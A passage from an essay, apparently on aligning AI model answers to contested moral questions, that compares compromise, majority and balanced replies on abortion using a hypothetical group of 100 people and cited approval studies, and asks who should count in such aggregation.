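The arbitration answer would stay the same even if 98 people said yes to both and one person held each of the other views. In the original group, 90 of the 100 people reject it, and many of them would not consider it even half right. Someone who believes that abortion is killing does not think it becomes acceptable early in pregnancy, and someone who believes it is a woman's right may not think that right ends later. The compromise is easier to defend as a law that both sides could tolerate than as an answer to the moral question.

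The range-of-views answer would probably be the most popular assistant reply of the three. Based on the average approval scores from Stray and colleagues, a balanced reply gets higher overall approval than one arguing the majority's side unless that majority exceeds about 78 percent. Abortion is a harder case than most, though. Conservatives' approval fell 26 percent when they got a balanced reply instead of one on their own side, and Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to the other side appearing at all. Their balanced format, with one paragraph for each side, would also leave out the 10 people in the middle.

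All three answers start from the same 100 people and count them equally. Someone who could become pregnant counts no more than someone who could not, and a fetus doesn't count at all. Conitzer and colleagues note that beings who cannot state their preferences, such as small children and animals, may need others to represent them. The 55 and the 35 disagree partly about whether a fetus is such a being, so a developer cannot decide who counts without taking a side on the question the rule was supposed to settle.
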